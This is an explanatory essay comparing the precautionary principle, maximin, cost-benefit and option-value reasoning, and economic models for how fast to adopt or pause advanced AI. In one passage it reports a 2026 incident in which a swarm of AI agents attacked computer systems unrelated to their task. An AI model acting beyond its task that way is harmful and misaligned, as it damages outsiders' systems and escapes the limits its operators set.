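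Their first argument is that repeated exposure to a small risk eventually makes ruin nearly certain. If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of ruin after n independent exposures is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in ten thousand, that chance is about 1 percent after 100 exposures, 63 percent after 10,000 and more than 99 percent after 50,000. They conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. Their second argument is that ruin lasts forever, so the harm is infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected cost, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

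Taleb and colleagues argue that their rule covers too few activities to cause paralysis. Crossing the road, for example, can kill the person crossing but not everyone else. Small-scale nuclear power does mainly local damage, and scientists have studied its risks at length, so Taleb and colleagues would leave it to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops because the crops can spread and interbreed with wild plants. They accuse Sunstein of ignoring the difference between local harm and global ruin when he criticises people's trust in nature. Nature, they argue, deserves trust because it has a long record of surviving small variations.

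The argument from repetition is sound for a risk that people keep taking and that never shrinks. It does not show that a single exposure is as bad as certain ruin. If the risk started at one in ten thousand and better safety halved it each time, the total risk would stay below two in ten thousand, however often people repeated the activity.

Phillips-Robins calls it implausible to treat extinction as infinitely bad, since people accept some risk of death for the sake of other things they value. Taleb and colleagues would reject the comparison between one person's death and the end of civilisation. But treating ruin as infinitely bad creates another problem for their rule when both acting and not acting could lead to ruin. Research on dangerous pathogens, for example, might cause the next pandemic or help to stop it. If allowing the research and banning it could each end in infinite loss,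 the expected loss is infinite either way, and the calculation cannot rank them. Their rule is then open to the same objection as the strong form of the precautionary principle, that it gives no guidance.

Some defenders of precaution treat certain risks as practically zero, and others let people ignore very small risks. Otherwise, the slightest increase in the risk of catastrophe would outweigh any benefit. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) proved that, given some technical assumptions, two natural ways of ignoring very small risks have awkward consequences.

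A regulator that ignores small differences in catastrophic risk can end up with circular preferences. If each of a hundred policies is slightly more profitable and very slightly more dangerous than the one before, the regulator prefers each to its predecessor. But the last is much more dangerous than the first, so the regulator also prefers the first to the last. A regulator that instead ignores any risk below a fixed level could approve ten products whose risks are each below that level but together exceed it. Stefánsson concludes that such a regulator could not judge products or regions one at a time, but would have to assess at once every policy it will ever consider.

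These proofs apply only where people can at least say which outcomes are more likely than others. Steel, who defends precaution in such cases, responds by giving up some of the standard conditions of rational choice. Stewart (2021) reports in *General Cautions about Precaution* that philosophers disagree about how much an earlier proof of this kind, by Martin Peterson, weakens the precautionary principle.

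### Break-even analysis and Sunstein's later position

In his 2024 article, Sunstein looks for a method that needs less information than full cost-benefit analysis but is less extreme than maximin. When regulators know a range of outcomes, they can use break-even analysis to check whether a measure would pay for itself across that range. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, even if it doesn't know which benefits in that range are most likely. Likewise, it should not ban a technology that costs society $500 million and brings benefits of at least $600 million.

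A range of probabilities can also be enough to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. If a precaution would prevent a $100 billion loss that has a 1 to 5 percent chance of happening, its expected benefit is between $1 billion and $5 billion. It is worth buying at $500 million but not at $6 billion. At $2 billion, it is worth buying only if the true probability is above 2 percent.

Break-even calculations almost never help under pure Knightian uncertainty, when the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. Sunstein imagines a technology whose benefits could be anything from zero to about $2 trillion, and whose costs could be anything from zero to human extinction. No break-even calculation can settle whether to allow it. He considers it arbitrary to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, as some people would, because not knowing the odds is no reason to think them equal.

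He proposes that before using maximin, regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin favours a ban, but the possible loss is too small to justify giving up such a large gain. If the worst case were mass death and the gain were modest, maximin would be much more attractive. To answer these questions, regulators need a rough sense of how much better or worse each outcome is, but they don't need probabilities.

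Budgets also limit how much precaution is possible. A society might face twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability and twenty terrible but not catastrophic hazards, some with a 90 percent chance of happening. If it spent everything it could on the catastrophes, it might have nothing left for the other hazards. Strict precautions can also eliminate what Sunstein calls "miracles", a new technology's best possible outcomes. He expects that eliminating the worst cases of AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

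Sunstein concludes that maximin has a limited role. He thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case costs little. No simple rule, in his view, is adequate for the hardest cases. But he considers strong protective measures against AI risks, climate change and pandemics reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if the measures sometimes turn out to be excessive. He describes the article's conclusion as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

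### The case for estimating the probabilities anyway

Phillips-Robins, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, recommends that American agencies apply quantified cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks instead of the precautionary principle. He argues that maximin offers little help with practical policy. No measure against pandemics eliminates the worst case, so officials cannot use the rule to decide which measures to fund or how much to spend. Limiting precaution to plausible threats still requires probabilities, because officials need some idea of the odds to decide what is plausible.

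Estimates of expected cost can be misleading when nobody knows how likely the extreme outcomes are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated a 90 percent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by two to five degrees, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of more. If the probabilities follow a normal curve, warming above six degrees is very unlikely. If they follow a fat-tailed curve, on which extreme outcomes are much more common, the chance of warming above ten degrees is more than 1 percent. Nobody knows which curve is right. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, on certain assumptions, a fat enough tail makes the expected cost infinite. Analysts can avoid this by capping the possible loss, but the result then depends heavily on where they set the cap.

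The value assigned to the worst case matters just as much. Richard Posner's minimum estimate for the cost of human extinction was $600 trillion. At Sunstein's $6 million per life, 200 million deaths would cost $1,200 trillion, twice Posner's minimum for the death of everyone.

A tiny probability can also dominate a decision if the possible loss is large enough. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator might create a strange form of matter that would destroy the earth. If extinction is bad enough, even a minute chance of this could justify banning accelerators. Phillips-Robins answers that officials should be more sceptical of a claim when its stakes are enormous, because most policies have modest effects and an extraordinary estimate is often a mistake. He therefore wants agencies to explain their reasoning convincingly in words whenever their case relies on a very small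 chance of a very large loss.

Expected costs alone can justify a lot of precaution. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a society that weighs the gains from advanced AI against the risk of extinction. Its ideal planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even a long-run risk that seems almost negligible, especially if the planner cares a lot about the future. This result doesn't depend on maximin or on assuming infinite harm, but it does require a numerical estimate of the risk.

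## How are these arguments used for and against slowing advanced AI?

Proposals to slow AI range from a two-week delay to a worldwide ban. Some resemble the strong form of the precautionary principle, while others are closer to buying an option. Their supporters also differ on which outcome is irreversible and how they expect to learn more.

### Stop, prepare to stop, or slow down

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. This is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, because the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to build the technology. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*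 (Bostrom, 2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go further and want the ban to cover research into better algorithms as well, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

For these groups, the irreversible outcome is extinction or a permanent loss of control, and they hope to learn from research that doesn't require building the dangerous system. Their ban would also keep open the option of building superintelligence later. But the ban would never end if experts never agreed, so keeping that option is worth the sacrifice only if research has a fair chance of settling the question.

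MIRI has also proposed an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development if governments decide they must. MIRI wants governments to use it, but someone who doubts that AI is that dangerous could still want the switch to exist. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a related request in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

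Both proposals resemble buying an option. Governments would pay now for monitoring and agreements, and would benefit only if they later needed to stop or slow AI development. The irreversible step is passing the point after which nobody can do so. An off switch has no value if no evidence would persuade a government to use it, just as an environmental study has no value if the agency ignores it.

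Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants developers to slow down by set steps, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators inside the companies. He also wants a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successor, and he wants the government to have the power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk.

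Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the legal wait would last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, during which staff may use a new model for safety and security work but not to make later models more capable. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January, a considerable delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

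Most of this resembles buying an option, because development continues and the delay is meant to produce information. The power to block a model is closer to the strong form of the precautionary principle, applied to one model at a time.

In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained why he thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause of at least six months. The models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant extent. He thought that using them to study the dangers of advanced AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show many of the problems that researchers need to solve, so he expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. A delay in 2023 would have been like giving up a year's income in the forest example without getting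 any research in return.

Amodei fears letting AI improve AI faster than people can understand or control it. He cites a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The attack did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Amodei has a commercial interest in how governments regulate his industry, and he acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit itself.

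The American legal scholar Matthew Tokson argues for regulating AI using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of leaving AI alone is extinction, and the worst result of regulating it is slower growth and later cures, a regulator following this rule should regulate. The argument doesn't depend on learning more about AI, so it also gives no reason ever to relax the rules. It is weaker if regulation could also lead to extinction, for instance by letting less careful developers take the lead.

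### Does society learn by waiting or by doing?

Economists who model these choices reach different conclusions largely because they assume different kinds of learning. Some assume that information arrives with time alone (learning by waiting), and others that it arrives only when people use the technology (learning by doing).

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about the danger by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. Suppose they start with a 25 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a rate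 of 10 percent a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 11 percent.

A sector should adopt a new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it if it proves harmful. The best policy therefore starts with the sectors where misuse would do the least damage, and adoption typically speeds up as confidence in the technology grows. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

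Acemoglu and Lensman also found that slower adoption can be better when a technology improves faster, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power. When the long-run gains are enormous, a disaster would sacrifice far more than a short delay. The caution comes from irreversibility, since the planner in the model does not dislike risk itself.

These results depend on the assumption that the danger becomes apparent at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. In the 2023 version of the paper, Acemoglu and Lensman defended this mainly as a simplification, but added that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use.

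In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people learn about AI's harms by using it. His model has two periods. Full adoption of AI brings a benefit b in each period, but with probability μ it also does harm d, which is greater than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the level of adoption, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Benefits and harms in the second period count for a fraction δ of those in the first.

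Take b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. If nobody can learn anything, society should adopt AI when 1 − 4μ is positive, which means when the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If society can learn and can also withdraw the technology, full adoption is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the benefit in the second period, which society collects only if AI proves harmless, because otherwise it stops using it. The total is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which is 1.9/4.9, or about 39 percent. At a 30 percent chance of harm, for example, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator of this threshold, which would make it 61 percent, but its own payoff equation gives 39.)

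If adoption is irreversible, a society that adopts fully and then discovers the harm has to live with it. Full adoption is then the best choice only when μ is below b/((1 + δ)d − δb), which is 1/6.7, or about 15 percent. Above that level, it may be better to adopt partially at first, then fully if no harm appears. Solving Gans's payoff equations with these numbers gives the following first-period adoption levels.

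| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | About 69% |
| 27% | None | Full | About 45% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

When the chance of harm is 20 percent, the prospect of learning makes society more cautious about an irreversible technology, as in the forest example. At 27 percent, it makes society less cautious, because a limited trial is the only way to find out whether AI is safe. If society could learn by waiting, it wouldn't need the trial. If a laboratory test were certain to reveal any harm by the second period, society should still adopt AI fully at once when the chance of harm is below 15 percent. Above that level, it should wait for the result before adopting any.

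Gans thinks laboratory tests suit products such as drugs and buildings better than uses of AI that change how people behave. AI in schools, for instance, might discourage students at first and later give them personal tuition, so a short test could mislead. He is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which, unlike extinction, a society can survive and learn from. Even if extinction is treated as a very large harm, with a d of, say, 1,000, learning raises the acceptable chance of harm only from 0.1 percent to about 0.19 percent.

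Regulators and researchers can learn about AI without either releasing it fully or merely waiting. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that regulators first decide whether to release an AI system at once or try it in a restricted "sandbox", and then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Gans suggests paying for research into several AI designs, so that there is an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful. This would also keep options open, without slowing anyone down.

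### A speed limit that follows the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale back down. Scaling up and waiting both produce information, but scaling up may lock in something dangerous, while waiting postpones the benefits.

The regulator does not know everything the firm knows, or exactly what the firm wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology in each period and changes as evidence comes in. To set the cap, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. They prove two theorems about this limit:

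- It gives society the best guaranteed average result, whatever extra information the firm has and however much more willing than society it is to take risks.
- If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would still have reason to follow at every later stage.

A firm may choose to go slower than the cap, which does not harm society in this model. The firm gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from harm, so news bad enough to make the firm hold back would also be reason for society to hold back.

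The model assumes that the technology is either good, so that more is always better, or bad, so that more is always worse. It also assumes that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and that the regulator can see how far the firm has gone and can enforce the cap. The model has only one firm, so the theorems do not cover a rival company or country that ignores the limit. The guarantee resembles maximin, but it covers only what the regulator does not know about the firm. The regulator still needs a probability that the technology is bad, and Sunstein doubts that anyone has one for AI.

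A fixed wait of 14 or 90 days is not adaptive in this sense, because it lasts equally long whether the evidence is reassuring or alarming. Amodei's proposal to block models that lack matching gains in safety is closer to being adaptive. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit for AI should be, and they think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight.

### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the risks of superintelligence for decades, argues that delay also causes irreversible losses. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette.

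In his simplest calculation, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more with it, if all goes well. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

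The choice in that calculation is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. With a starting risk of 20 percent, his formula gives these delays:

- If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, launch at once, since waiting achieves too little.
- If it falls by 10 percent a year, wait about eight months.
- If it falls by 50 percent a year, wait about two and a half years.
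- If it falls by 90 percent a year, wait about fifteen months, because the work is soon done.

Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest when they have a finished system to study but haven't yet released it widely. He therefore advises moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing for a few months or years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei also wants to learn from real systems, but he thinks today's models are already informative and dangerous enough to justify slowing down now.

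Bostrom explicitly counts only people who are already alive. If future generations also count, extinction is a much greater loss, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could then be worthwhile. The surgery comparison also has a weakness, because a patient accepts a risk to their own life, whereas whoever launches superintelligence accepts it for everybody, including people who would refuse.

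### Pauses that go wrong

Even a pause of the right length could do harm if governments ran it badly. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. A pause that comes too early may discredit later warnings. Work may move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance in a sudden and more dangerous leap afterwards. A temporary ban may become permanent, or the apparatus that enforces it may make governments more totalitarian. The last two dangers may be irreversible, so the option argument applies to them too.

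Advocates of slowing down can design policies that meet some of these objections. Amodei would combine domestic rules with controls on chip exports to China and stronger security against theft. Bostrom thinks a pause is less dangerous when a leading company uses up part of its own lead, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that any such lead is now only a few months. An off switch avoids the losses from pausing early, but giving someone the power to enforce a pause would still be dangerous.

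Bronwyn Howell, of the American Enterprise Institute, objects to precautionary AI rules because they rely on regulators identifying risks in advance. Howell doubts that anyone can do this for generative AI, whose effects depend on how people use it. That difficulty is a good reason to watch products closely after release, which fits Gans's case for learning by doing. But Howell's argument is less reassuring about the most powerful systems, because nobody can promise that unforeseeable effects will be reversible.

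Another common objection is that the same reasoning would have delayed the industrial revolution. This seems right about the strong form of the precautionary principle. Nobody in 1780 could have shown that steam power was safe, and burning coal did turn out to have lasting effects on the climate. The objection also counts against Acemoglu and Lensman's model, which implies slow adoption of any powerful new technology that might do great and irreversible damage. It is weaker against the option argument, which supports waiting only where people would learn something by waiting. People learned about steam engines mostly by running them, and when a boiler exploded, engineers could study the wreck and build a better one. The two sides disagree about whether AI developers could recover from their worst mistakes in the same way.
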